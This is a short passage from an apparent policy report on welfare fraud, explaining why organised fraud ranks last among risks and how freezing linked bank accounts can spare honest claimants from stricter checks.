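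Organised fraud ranks last, even though it can cost billions, because the loss is spread across taxpayers and agencies can sometimes recover part of it. It would rank higher for a programme with a fixed budget, where every false claim takes money from an eligible person. Organised fraud can also provoke a rushed crackdown, as it did in the Netherlands. An agency that can stop an organised group by freezing a few linked bank accounts may therefore spare thousands of honest claimants from stricter checks.
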